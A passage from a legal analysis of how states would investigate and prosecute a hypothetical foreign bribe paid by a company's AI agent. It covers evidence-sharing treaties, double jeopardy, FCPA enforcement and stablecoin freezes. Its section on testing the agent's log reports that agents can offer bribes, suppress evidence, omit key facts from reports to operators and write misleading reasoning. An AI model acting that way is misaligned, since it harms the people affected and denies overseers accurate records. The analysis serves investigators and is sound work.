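Because the company is outside France, the judge must notify the Irish authorities at the same time. The Irish authorities have 10 days to object. If they do not, the host must send the data when that period ends. They could not object that Irish law requires intention, because the Regulation removes the dual criminality check for a list of serious offences that includes corruption. The argument from Variant C would therefore fail in an EU case even where it might succeed under Article 9(2). Emergency orders have an eight-hour deadline, but they require an imminent threat to life, safety or critical infrastructure, and a corrupt port contract is unlikely to pose one.

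The judge can also order the host to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible extension of 30. Both kinds of order cover only data the host is storing when the order arrives, so neither can recover what it has already deleted. The Regulation doesn't cover financial services, so the judge would probably need another way to get a crypto exchange's files, even if the exchange is in the EU.

The system may work unevenly at first. A companion directive governs how providers appoint their representatives. In March, the Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not shown they had fully put the directive into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026).

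### Two treaties that are not yet in force

The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol would let investigators ask a foreign provider directly for a customer's name, address and similar details. If the provider did not answer within 30 days, the investigators could turn to its government. The Protocol also sets time limits for governments to obtain traffic data, such as the time and destination of a message. According to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, 52 states have signed the Protocol, including the United Kingdom and the United States, but four have ratified it, one fewer than it needs to take effect.

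Even if the Protocol were in force, it would mainly help investigators identify account holders. The AI agent's instructions and written reasoning are content, which the Protocol's faster procedures cover only in emergencies.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is broader. It provides for the exchange of electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so it would cover most serious bribery. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that 96 countries have signed it, but only three have ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam on its page *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. The United Kingdom and Ireland have signed, and the United States has not. The Emirates were not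 on the Dutch list in September, but the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) notes that the treaty is open for signature until 31 December 2026.

This treaty could eventually help most with countries outside the Budapest Convention, which may include State P. But ratification is slow, and civil society groups and technology companies are wary of the treaty because of Russia's role in its origins.

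| Route | Status in early December 2026 | What it can obtain | Time limit | Can the SFO use it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual legal assistance | In force | Whatever the requested state can compel under its own law | None in the Convention or UNCAC; 45 plus 90 days between the UK and EU states | Yes |
| UK–US agreement | In force since October 2022 | Data that American providers hold for users | Normally 7 days | Yes |
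| e-Evidence Regulation | In force since August 2026 | Data that providers in the EU market store, except financial services | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | No |
| Second Protocol | 4 of 5 ratifications | Mainly customer details and traffic data | 30 days for a direct request | Not yet |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | 3 of 40 ratifications | Electronic evidence of serious crimes | No general limit | Not yet |

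### The SFO's requests in the test case

**The UK company.** The SFO can order the company to produce documents under the Criminal Justice Act 1987. In *R (KBR Inc) v SFO* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that this power does not cover documents held abroad by a foreign company with no presence in the UK. But the company here is British, and its staff can download the Irish logs from London. The SFO needs no foreign state's help to get these records, provided the company still has them and hands them all over.

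An order also alerts the company, which might then delete the logs. The SFO should therefore get the cloud host and the developer to preserve their copies before it contacts the company. The UK–US agreement lets UK authorities send preservation requests straight to an American provider, and it does not limit them to offences with a maximum sentence of three years or more.

**The cloud host.** If the host is American, the SFO can seek an overseas production order for the data, even though the servers are in Ireland. The nationality of the company that controls the data matters much more here than the country where the model ran, although that country is very important for jurisdiction. An American host might hesitate to send data from Ireland to London, because EU data protection law restricts disclosure to foreign authorities and the EU is not part of the UK–US agreement. The SFO could then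 send a request to Ireland instead, and would have to start with one if the host were an Irish company with no American presence.

**The developer.** A production order should cover the company's instructions and the model's replies, if the developer kept them, because the developer processed that data for a user. The SFO must make a traditional request to the United States to get the exact model and its safety tests. This is likely to be slow, and the developer may retire the model in the meantime, so the SFO should ask the developer early on to keep a working copy.

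If the official used an American email service, the SFO could seek an order for the account. The agreement normally requires the United Kingdom to notify the country where the account holder is, but the United Kingdom may skip the notice if it would impede the investigation. Here it probably would, because notice to State P might reach the official's friends.

**The stablecoin issuer.** The transfers are already public, so the SFO needs the issuer's help only to find out who first received the tokens or to freeze any that remain. An issuer may not count as storing or processing data for the public under the UK–US agreement, so a traditional request is safer.

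**State P.** The tender file would show what the official did for the company. If State P's government wants to protect the official, it can leave the request unanswered or find a ground to refuse. Without State P's help, the SFO can still use public sources to prove who held the office, and can call an expert to show that State P's written law does not permit the payment.

The exchange in the Emirates holds the only file likely to contain the brother's identity documents and bank details. The SFO can trace the tokens to the exchange on the public ledger, but it cannot compel an exchange with no British business to name a customer. The exchange might answer voluntarily if the SFO asks it directly. Otherwise the SFO must wait for Emirati prosecutors to act, and UNCAC sets no deadline for them.

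The SFO's requests are therefore most likely to stall in State P and the Emirates. That would make it hard to prove that the brother received the money, but it need not end the case, because offering a bribe is itself a crime. If the log from Ireland contains the email that offered the official $60,000, and the company's records show that the director ordered it, the SFO can charge the director without the evidence from the Emirates.

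### Testing the AI agent's record

The case would then rest largely on a log written by software and stored by the defendant. An English court would presume that the computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. This presumption has a poor reputation because the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers using figures from its faulty Horizon accounting system. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. By statute, if a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the prosecution must also prove that the information was accurate. This could apply to a log entry that calls the recipient "the official's brother", since the entry may only repeat what somebody typed.

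Riper quotes a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which American judges may soon have to apply. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony, but it exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. The rule would apply most clearly to a machine's conclusions, such as a model's explanation of why it paid the brother. A plain record that a transfer went out at 10:42 looks more like an ordinary business record.

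#### Whether the log is complete

Investigators can compare the log with records that the company does not control. The public ledger shows three transfers, so a log that lists only two is incomplete. The cloud host's records should contain each call the software made to the model, and the email provider's should contain each message. If the host recorded 400 calls from the company's account during the bid and the log contains 380, the company has to explain the other 20. The UK–US agreement also lets the United Kingdom require providers to certify that their records are authentic, or that no records exist.

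A log's reliability depends partly on who could edit it, which may include the AI agent. Many models suppressed evidence in Rivasseau's simulation, so a log that the agent could alter deserves less trust than one that a separate program wrote to storage the agent could not reach.

Investigators should also get the full log and not just the AI agent's report to its operator, because the report can omit the important part, as it did in the episode with OpenAI's test tokens. Riper recommends using an "interview" with the agent afterwards only to find underlying records, because its answers may contain errors, omissions or after-the-fact rationalisations.

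#### Whether a rerun gives the same result

An expert could give the same model the same instructions and see whether it offers a bribe again. The result may differ each time, because models usually generate text partly at random. The expert would also have to recreate all the input the AI agent received, including the official's replies. The test requires the exact version of the model, not a newer one with the same brand name, as well as the developer's background instructions and the operator's software.

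One rerun therefore proves very little, but a hundred could be informative. If the AI agent offered a bribe in 60 of them, a bribe was a likely result of the director's instructions. The director may not have known this, so the result would support an inference of intention in Variant B only if the director had seen similar tests or a warning based on them. If the company's defence is that it told the agent not to offer bribes, the expert can also run the model with and without that instruction. If the rate is 60% either way, a court deciding whether the company had adequate procedures might conclude that the instruction was ineffective.

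If the AI agent does not pay the bribe again when rerun, that would not clear anyone, because the ledger and the emails show what it originally did. A rerun can only help investigators estimate how likely the bribe was.

#### Whether written reasoning proves a motive

The text a model writes before it acts is not a reliable account of what caused the act. This matters if a prosecutor wants the jury to read a log entry such as "Paying the brother will secure the official's support" as a confession. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they used. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. An AI agent could likewise log a respectable reason for a payment, such as a consulting fee, and leave out the real one.

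Even an accurate account would not show what the director meant, but the sentence is still useful evidence of what the payment was for. It connects the $60,000 to the contract, which helps to show that the money was not a loan or a fee. The prosecutor can support it with the emails and the timing of the transfers.

To use a sentence in the AI agent's log against the director, the prosecutor has to show that the director saw it. The most valuable record may therefore be the list of who opened the log and when. If the director read the sentence on Monday and approved the second transfer on Tuesday, the prosecutor hardly needs to know why the model wrote it.

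## When several states can prosecute, or none does

While the SFO gathers evidence, State P may open a case against the same director, and Ireland might open one because of the servers. Or all three could assume that another state is handling it. International law has only loose rules for deciding which state should prosecute when several want to, and even fewer for when none does.

### Consultation without a ranking

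When more than one Party to the OECD Convention has jurisdiction over a bribe, Article 4(3) requires them to consult, if one of them asks, "with a view to determining the most appropriate jurisdiction for prosecution". The Convention does not define "appropriate", rank territory above nationality, or give priority to the state that started first. It also has no procedure for Parties that fail to agree, so each can then prosecute on its own.

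In the test case, only the United Kingdom, Ireland and the United States are Parties, so the consultation could leave out the country whose official took the money. UNCAC covers some of this gap. Under Article 42(5), members that learn of each other's investigations into the same conduct must consult "as appropriate" to coordinate their actions. Under Article 47, they must consider transferring a case so that one state handles all of it, but neither article requires them to reach a particular result.

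The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Further Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (2009, revised 2021) is more detailed but not legally binding. It encourages countries to coordinate as early as feasible, to consult until the case is over and to consider joint investigation teams. They should also pay "due attention" to the risk of prosecuting the same person in several countries for the same conduct, but the recommendation does not ban such prosecutions.

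Early contact also reduces the risk that State P's police will alert the company before the SFO has secured the AI agent's log.

### Trying the same person twice

Most legal systems forbid a second trial for the same offence after a final conviction or acquittal. So does the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but the UN committee that interprets it has held since 1987 that the ban covers only a second trial in the same state.

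The European Union goes further by applying the rule across all member states, under Article 50 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights. A final French verdict on the director would therefore stop an Irish trial for the same acts. In *Gözütok and Brügge* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a settlement with a prosecutor can have the same effect if it ends the case for good. A British verdict no longer counts under Article 50 because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

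Elsewhere, national law decides whether a foreign verdict bars a second trial. English courts accept an earlier foreign verdict on the same facts as a bar, as Lord Diplock noted in *Treacy*, the case about the blackmail letter. American courts do not, because an act that breaks the laws of two sovereigns is two offences, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v United States* (2019). France's highest court also allowed a second prosecution in 2018, when it upheld the oil trader Vitol's conviction over kickbacks in Iraq, although Vitol had already pleaded guilty in New York over the same scheme.

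Brazil and the United States have both prosecuted Charles Finkel, a former executive of a Swiss printing company's Brazilian subsidiary. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026), a Brazilian court convicted him of bribery-related offences in 2019, but an appeal court overturned the conviction in June 2022. Four months later, American prosecutors filed a sealed complaint over bribes of more than $14 million to a Brazilian tax official. Finkel pleaded guilty in New York in October 2026.

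If an English court convicted or acquitted the director in the test case, State P could still hold its own trial, unless its law forbade one. But it could not have the director extradited from London, because the UK's Extradition Act 2003 bars extradition where the English double jeopardy rule would prevent a second trial. The director would therefore risk arrest for State P's trial only when travelling abroad.

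### Sharing a penalty

Companies usually settle, so the more common problem is paying twice for the same bribe. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* attributes the growth of joint settlements largely to foreign governments that want more say in American cases, and to American authorities that welcome partners with useful resources.

In January 2020 the aircraft maker Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to three countries:

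| Country | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | €2,083 million | 58% |
| United Kingdom | €984 million | 27% |
| United States | €531 million | 15% |

The American share was small because American prosecutors gave Airbus credit for what it was paying France. They set the penalty for bribery at about $2.09 billion, then deducted up to $1.80 billion, which left about $294 million. The rest of the American share was for breaches of arms export rules. Without the credit, Airbus would have paid both countries in full for overlapping conduct. None of the three payments went to the countries whose officials were involved.

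Such credits are harder to arrange when countries settle years apart. Koenig & Bauer Banknote Solutions, another Swiss printing company, resolved a bribery case with the Swiss authorities in 2017. In October 2026 it agreed to pay Brazil about R$69.2 million over related conduct. Morrison Foerster reports that the company now intends to seek a partial refund of the Swiss payments.

The 2021 Recommendation also says that a settlement in one country should not obstruct prosecutions in other countries or protect other people involved. The UK company could therefore settle with the SFO and still face a case in State P, and the director could still face trial in London.

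### Handing over the accused

Article 10 of the Convention makes foreign bribery an extraditable offence under every extradition treaty between Parties. If two Parties have no such treaty, the Party asked to extradite may treat the Convention as the legal basis. Conduct within Article 1 automatically satisfies any dual criminality requirement, so an extradition request in Variant C would have the same problem with intention as a request for evidence. Other conditions, such as the rule that limited the charges against Bankman-Fried, come from national law and treaties.

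Under the Convention, a Party that refuses extradition solely because the person is its national must submit the case to its own authorities for prosecution. UNCAC imposes the same duty, but only if the other state requests it. Prosecutors need not bring charges if they think the evidence is too weak. The duty does not apply if the Party refuses extradition for another reason, such as poor prison conditions.

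The United Kingdom extradites its citizens, but a judge can refuse if a substantial measure of the conduct took place there and extradition would not be in the interests of justice. In 2018 the High Court relied on this rule when it refused to send Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking American government computers, to the United States. A director who gave the order in London could make the same argument. Such a refusal would not be based on nationality, so Article 10 would not oblige the United Kingdom to submit the case to its prosecutors, though they could still take it up.

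#### BizJet

Extradition can take many years even when nobody disputes jurisdiction. BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company in Oklahoma, belonged to the German group Lufthansa Technik. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Former Executives of Lufthansa Subsidiary Bizjet Charged with Foreign Bribery*, four of its managers bribed officials in Mexico, Panama and Brazil to win contracts. Two pleaded guilty on 5 January 2012, and prosecutors filed an indictment the same day against the other two, chief executive Bernd Kowalewski and sales manager Jald Jensen. The company settled for $11.8 million in March 2012. When the court unsealed the indictment in April 2013, Kowalewski and Jensen were both believed to be abroad.

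Kowalewski's arrest came in Amsterdam in March 2014. He waived extradition that June, Business Insurance (2014) reported, and pleaded guilty in July.

Jensen's case took 12 years longer. La Prensa's *El estadounidense capturado en Barú está acusado de otorgar sobornos* reports that he had apparently lived for years in Puerto Armuelles, Panama, where he ran a business. Interpol and Panamanian border police caught him in May 2026, and a court authorised his extradition on 18 May. Panama handed him over in September. The Justice Department announced his guilty plea on 30 October 2026, almost 15 years after the indictment.

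Panama also had grounds to prosecute, since one of the alleged payments was $20,000 to the chief mechanic of its civil aviation authority. But nobody has been convicted there. In April 2014 Panamanian prosecutors asked to shelve the case while they waited for the United States to answer requests for legal assistance, and La Prensa found no sign of progress since then.

BizJet's bank records and the testimony of cooperating colleagues could still be useful after 15 years. The same delay would do more damage in the test case, because the developer would probably have retired the model before an expert could rerun it.

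### When each state leaves the case to another

Article 5 of the Convention leaves prosecutors their discretion but forbids them to be influenced by national economic interest, the effect on relations with another state, or the identity of the people or companies involved. The OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) add that prosecutors should decide on professional grounds, free of improper political influence. No court enforces Article 5 between states. Instead, the Parties review one another's performance.

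The limits of Article 5 became clear in 2006, when the SFO dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE's contracts with Saudi Arabia after Saudi representatives threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The House of Lords held in 2008 that the decision was lawful because the SFO's director had acted out of concern for British lives. American prosecutors kept investigating BAE, which pleaded guilty in 2010, though not to bribery, and paid a $400 million fine.

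#### The American pause and the new guidelines

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions, and to review existing ones. He argued that excessive enforcement hurt American competitiveness. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) ended the pause on 9 June.

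Besides the priorities on American companies, national security and large bribes, the guidelines favour cases linked to drug cartels and other international criminal organisations. A senior official must approve every new investigation. Prosecutors should also consider whether a foreign authority is "willing and able" to take the case.

The policy is hard to reconcile with Article 5. The guidelines disclaim any focus on the payer's nationality, but they make economic harm to American companies an important factor, which looks like a consideration of national economic interest. The best defence of the policy is that every prosecutor's office has limited staff and must set priorities.

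Justice Department officials have said they would not hesitate to refer a case with a weak American link to their foreign counterparts, according to Davis Polk's *Deputy Attorney General Delivers Keynote* (2025). Paul Weiss' *DOJ FCPA Guidelines End the Enforcement Pause* reports that Matthew Galeotti, who led the department's Criminal Division, spoke in June 2025 of pursuing conduct that "genuinely impacts the United States". In December he said that the department looks at the effect on American interests and not at where a company is located, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Leadership Talks FCPA, White Collar Enforcement* (2025).

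#### What American prosecutors have done

Mondaq describes criminal FCPA enforcement in 2025 as "down but not out". These are some of the results from 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Defendant | Recipients of the bribes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Liberty Mutual, an American insurer | Officials at Indian state banks | No charges, but it gave up $4.7 million in profits |
| September 2025 | Carl Zaglin, a Georgia businessman | Honduran officials | Convicted, later sentenced to eight years |
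| November 2025 | TIGO Guatemala, a telephone company | Guatemalan legislators | Settled for more than $118 million |
| December 2025 | Alexandro Rovirosa, a Mexican living in Texas | Officials at Mexico's state oil company | Convicted |
| February 2026 | Charles Hobson, a former coal executive | Egyptian officials | Convicted |
| March 2026 | Alfonso Wilson, a Texas businessman | An official at a subsidiary of the same oil company | Pleaded guilty |
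| August 2026 | Asante Berko, a former investment banker | Ghanaian officials | Convicted |

Some of these cases are weak evidence about the new policy because they began before it. Hobson's case involved nearly $140 million in coal contracts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Coal Company Executive Convicted in International Bribery and Money Laundering Scheme*. Arnold & Porter's *The FCPA Still at Work* (2026) reports that prosecutors paused it after the February order and resumed it in April 2025. The TIGO Guatemala investigation reopened in 2020.

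Rovirosa is a better guide because prosecutors indicted him in August 2025, after the guidelines were issued. Willkie's *Texas businessman pleads guilty to FCPA violations involving a Mexican official* (2026) describes the plea of Wilson, a dual American and Mexican citizen. Both men had much stronger links to the United States than the UK company does.

American prosecutors may bring a case even when the bribe is small. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement Of The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) says the sums in the case against the Honduran consul general appear much lower than those in a typical FCPA action. But the alleged bribes in that case came from a company in Tennessee.

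#### Two readings of the American shift

Nephew argues in *A Year Later* (2026) that the pause, staffing cuts and reversals of sanctions have weakened American enforcement and global leadership. Good evidence supports this. Foley Hoag's *Anticorruption Enforcement And The FCPA* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's FCPA unit has roughly a dozen prosecutors and that the SEC's specialist unit appears to have effectively dissolved. The SEC brought no new FCPA cases in 2025. The Justice Department also missed the March 2025 meeting of the OECD's working group on bribery, though it attended in June. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Spring Review 2026* (2026) found that enforcement was still relatively slow in the first quarter of 2026.

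Department officials call the change "more of a pivot than a sea change" and say they have refused far more requests to close investigations or end settlements early than they have granted. Davis Polk counts more enforcement actions in 2025 than in the first year of the Biden administration. That comparison offers limited reassurance because annual totals are small and many cases take years to prepare. Opening fewer investigations in 2025 may not affect the number of convictions until around 2030.

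Under either reading, American prosecutors would probably leave the test case to British prosecutors, because the company is British and has only weak links to the United States.

### What 82 American cases show

Prosecutors elsewhere have long been able to count on the United States to take cases that they did not. *FCPA Enforcement* (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, 2026), a study for the consulting firm Secretariat, gives some idea of how much enforcement depended on this. It covers 82 criminal FCPA actions against companies that ended between April 2016 and January 2025, drawn from a dataset by Robert Luskin and Bridget Vuona. Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues used official documents and public reports to identify the countries where the bribery in each case took place, and grouped those countries into 11 regions. A case that spanned several regions counted once in each.

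South America appeared in 30 of the 82 cases, sub-Saharan Africa in 22, the Middle East and North Africa in 21, and Europe in only four. Brazil accounted for 25, largely because of the investigation into its state oil company, Petrobras. The bribery spanned more than one region in 41% of the cases. Parent companies based outside the United States accounted for 40 cases.

In 2019 the Gauvain Report, commissioned by the French government, accused the United States of using the FCPA as a weapon against European companies. The February 2025 order alleged that the FCPA was enforced excessively and hurt American companies. Stobwasser and colleagues reject both complaints. They argue that the Gauvain Report confused a company's home with the place where it paid bribes, and they find that enforcement held steady at eight to 11 actions a year. Luskin and Vuona had concluded that prosecutors applied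 their policies neutrally, and that outcomes differed mainly because of whether companies reported themselves and had offended before.

The geographic data are weaker evidence than the authors suggest, because they show where American prosecutors resolved cases, not necessarily where most bribery happens. A finding that European companies paid bribes in Africa also does not by itself refute the charge that prosecutors singled them out. Luskin and Vuona's comparison of outcomes is more relevant to that charge, although it cannot show which companies prosecutors never investigated. The study's summary also wrongly attributes over half of all regional appearances to sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa. The correct figure from its table is 43 of 144, or 30%.

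The number of foreign parent companies is the most useful figure here, because if the United States stops pursuing foreign companies with weak American links, other countries will have to take those cases or nobody will. Stobwasser and colleagues note that European authorities historically declined to pursue much of this conduct.

### The European taskforce

On 20 March 2025 the SFO, the Swiss Attorney General's office and France's national financial prosecutor created an International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce. According to Foley Hoag, the three offices will exchange information and coordinate strategy on cases. In *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, Kozlov (2026) sees recent developments as a sign that Europe is committed to upholding anti-corruption norms even without the United States.

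The taskforce does not give the three offices new jurisdiction or new powers to compel evidence. It mainly helps them decide early who will lead. In the test case, it would help only if the company had a French or Swiss connection, such as a sales office in Marseille. Ireland, where the log is, is not a member.

### Ranking the claims in the test case

No treaty ranks the five states, but four criteria produce a reasonable order. The strength of a state's claim to jurisdiction comes first, because a state without jurisdiction cannot try anyone. Its ability to bring the defendants to court comes second, followed by the evidence it already has and the harm it suffered. The table applies these criteria to the director and the company in Variant A.

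| Rank and state | Jurisdiction | Hold over the defendants | Evidence at home | Harm suffered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. United Kingdom | Strong | Both are in London | Company's records | Indirect |
| 2. State P | Strong | Only through the port contract | Tender file and the official | Greatest |
| 3. Ireland | Arguable | None | AI agent's log | Slight |
| 4. United States | Weak | None without extradition | Developer's and stablecoin issuer's records | Slight, unless an American bidder lost |
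| 5. United Arab Emirates | Weak | None | Exchange's customer file | Slight |

A trial in London with the director present would achieve more than one in State P without the director. A government that put harm first would still rank State P above the United Kingdom, and it would have a good argument, because State P's public was denied an honest tender.

The United Kingdom would therefore probably prosecute the director and the company. Ireland would most likely hand over the log and avoid a dispute about whether a server's work is an act in Ireland. American prosecutors would ask whether the British were willing and able to act, and would probably conclude that they were. The February 2025 order names deep-water ports among the assets that matter to American security, so Washington might take more interest if the port were strategically important, but its jurisdiction would still be weak.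 The Emirates could pursue the brother for laundering. Whether State P prosecuted the official would depend on how well connected the official was.

This arrangement's weak point is its reliance on the United Kingdom. The SFO chooses its cases and might decide that $60,000 is too small, although the Crown Prosecution Service could take the case instead. If neither did, Ireland and the United States would not have to step in. They still could, because a decision not to charge is not an acquittal, but the cloud records might be gone by then. States that defer to the SFO should therefore preserve their own evidence and ask it to set a deadline for its decision.

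In Variant C, where only the official and perhaps the brother committed an offence, State P would come first. If it protected the official and the Emirates did nothing, nobody would be prosecuted.

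## When the operator is unknown or out of reach

In Variant D, investigators do not know that a UK company sent the three transfers, so even the states with the strongest claims have nobody to put on trial. Investigators can still try to take the money and seek orders against the companies that handled it.

The investigators' best lead is the port contract. Whoever wins the tender has to sign a contract and send invoices, so unlike a thief, the winner can't profit anonymously. The winner is an obvious suspect but may not be guilty, because a consultant hoping for a commission might have paid the brother without telling the bidder.

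Investigators can ask other countries for help before they have identified a suspect, because Article 9 of the OECD Convention covers "criminal investigations". Under Article 6, any time limit on prosecution must leave an adequate period to investigate. England has no time limit for serious offences, so British prosecutors could charge the director even if tracing the wallet took ten years.

No court can try an unidentified person. If the authorities identify the director but cannot make an arrest, an English court can try the director in their absence, provided they know about the trial and choose to stay away. American federal courts cannot begin a trial in the defendant's absence.

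### Taking the bribe without a conviction

Article 3(3) of the Convention requires each Party to make the bribe and the proceeds of bribery liable to seizure and confiscation, or to impose financial penalties of comparable effect. It does not mention a conviction, but it is part of an article on punishing the offence, so a Party that confiscates only after a conviction probably complies. UNCAC goes slightly further by requiring its members to consider allowing confiscation without a conviction when the offender has died, fled or is absent, "or in other appropriate cases". An unknown payer looks like an appropriate case, but members may still decide against allowing it.

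Some countries' laws let the government sue the property instead of a person. In the United States, an investigator first gets a seizure warrant by showing a judge probable cause. The government then gives notice of the case, and anyone who wants the property back must file a signed claim that identifies them. If someone files a claim, the government must prove that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime in a way the statute covers. British civil recovery uses the same standard of proof. It also covers conduct abroad that was criminal there and would have been criminal in the United Kingdom.

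The government must prove a crime, but the official's crime is enough, so confiscation could work in Variant C as well as Variant D. If messages show the official agreeing to favour a bid for $60,000, the tokens are the proceeds of bribe-taking. Without such messages the case is weak, because the brother can say the money was for something else and the government may have no evidence to contradict him.

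American prosecutors might struggle to bring this case themselves. Their forfeiture law takes its list of foreign crimes from the money laundering statute, which refers to transactions that take place at least partly in the United States. These transfers probably did not. Acting on another country's behalf would be safer. A federal statute lets an American court restrain property for a foreign confiscation case and later enforce the foreign judgment. The two countries must have a treaty on such help, and UNCAC should qualify.

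State P could also claim the bribe as its own property. In *Attorney General for Hong Kong v Reid* (1994), the Privy Council ruled that a corrupt prosecutor held his bribes, and the New Zealand houses he had bought with them, on trust for the government that employed him. UNCAC requires its members to let other members bring such claims in their courts. State P's government is unlikely to bring one if it is protecting the official.

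### Orders to the stablecoin issuer

A court order is of little use if the brother can move the tokens before anyone carries it out. The issuer can stop him by blocking his address. In November 2023, Tether froze about $225 million of its dollar stablecoin during an American investigation of investment scams. In June 2025, the US Justice Department filed a forfeiture case against about $225.3 million in the same stablecoin, which it linked to such scams. The bribe in the test case is only $60,000, so this example does not show that an issuer would act as readily there.

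Under the U.S. Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025), American companies will soon be allowed to issue payment stablecoins only if they have the technology to comply with any "lawful order" and do comply. Such an order must require the issuer to seize, freeze, destroy ("burn") or block tokens it issued, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal. An issuer that materially violates the Act faces a penalty of up to $100,000 a day, plus up to another $100,000 a day if it does so knowingly.

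The issuer should be able to freeze the brother's tokens even though he is not its customer. Mondaq's *The GENIUS Act And Financial Crimes Compliance* explains that issuers must be able to freeze tokens held by people with whom they have no relationship, in any kind of wallet. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, has proposed a rule under which lawful orders would also cover tokens that change hands between third parties. Issuers would not have to monitor those transfers or report suspicious ones, so investigators would first have to find the brother's address.

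The order must come from a federal court or agency acting under federal law. An English freezing order or a decree from State P does not qualify, so either country would need the United States to obtain a federal order on its behalf. The Act also requires an order to be "final and valid", and an issuer might argue that a temporary freeze is not final. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers to Implement* (2026) reports that a seizure warrant would count. This weakens the issuer's argument, because judges grant such warrants at the start of a case.

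Some details are still unsettled. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) note that the proposed rule does not define "burn", and that the agencies discuss the separate duty to block illegal transactions mainly in connection with sanctions. The main banking regulator's final rule, issued in October, left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule, Establishing a Federal Framework for Payment*. Agencies had only proposed those standards by November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) gives 18 January 2027 as the Act's effective date.

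The Act bars exchanges from offering a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer can and will comply with lawful orders. This gives Tether, which is based in El Salvador, a strong reason to obey American courts. The rule would have less effect on an issuer that did not want American customers.

EU law has no close equivalent. The EU's 2023 regulation on crypto-assets requires issuers to be authorised, but prosecutors who want tokens frozen generally rely on national criminal procedure. A 2024 directive, which member states had to put into national law by 23 November 2026, provides for confiscation without a conviction when, for example, a suspect has died or absconded. The directive might help if a member state had charged the official, but not if it was looking for an unknown operator.

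All of these orders come too late once the brother has sold the tokens. Freezing them then would harm the exchange or a later customer, and American law protects innocent buyers. Investigators would have to trace the proceeds into the brother's bank account. UNCAC requires its members, including the United Arab Emirates, to allow the confiscation of property bought with criminal proceeds, as far as their legal systems permit. If he had cashed only the first two transfers, the issuer could still block the tokens from the third.

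### Orders to cloud hosts and developers

American investigators can send a provider a written request that requires it to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and they can renew the request for another 90. They don't need a court order or have to meet any standard of proof. The request can cover an American host's servers in Ireland, but it cannot restore deleted records or make the host start recording what the AI agent does. Investigators also need to know which account to ask about. In Variant D, they would probably start with the email containing the bribe offer and ask the email provider who used the address.

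Suspending the service is harder, because no American statute appears to let a prosecutor order a host to shut down a customer's AI agent over a suspected bribe. Under the All Writs Act, a federal court can make a third party help carry out an order it has already issued. In *United States v New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld the use of this power to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialled. A court could perhaps use it to make a host help with a seizure, but making the host switch off software to prevent a crime would go further.

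The serious crime prevention order in English law is a more promising route. The High Court can impose one on a company that has facilitated a serious offence, including foreign bribery, if this would protect the public. The applicant must prove the facilitation on the balance of probabilities, and the company's state of mind is irrelevant. But the court must disregard any conduct that the company can show was reasonable. Renting out servers in the ordinary way is surely reasonable, but continuing to run the AI agent after the SFO has shown the host evidence of two payments might not be.

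A host or developer can also act without an order, since its terms of service normally allow it to suspend accounts used for crime. Investigators should secure a copy of the records first, because suspension alerts the operator. They should also ask the host to stop only the AI agent if possible, because the same account might also run other services, such as a hospital's booking system.

Other states cannot compel the host if it is in a state that refuses to cooperate. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download cannot switch off other people's copies. In such a case, the stablecoin issuer may be the only company in the chain that a court can reach.

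| Measure | State with power over the company | What the applicant must show | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seize tokens through the issuer | United States | Probable cause | The brother may have sold them |
| Confiscate the tokens | United States, for itself or another country | Usually that they are more likely than not proceeds of crime | Needs evidence of a bribe |
| Freeze a wallet at a British crypto business | United Kingdom | Reasonable grounds for suspicion | Tokens may never reach one |
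| Freeze the brother's bank account | United Arab Emirates | Depends on Emirati law | Needs Emirati cooperation |
| Preserve records | United States, for American companies | Nothing beyond a written request | Covers only existing records |
| Suspend the AI agent | United Kingdom, for companies within its courts' reach | Facilitation, on the balance of probabilities | Host may have acted reasonably |

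### A company run by AI

These measures begin only after a bribe has been paid. Some scholars would instead tie every AI agent to an identifiable person before it acts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run.

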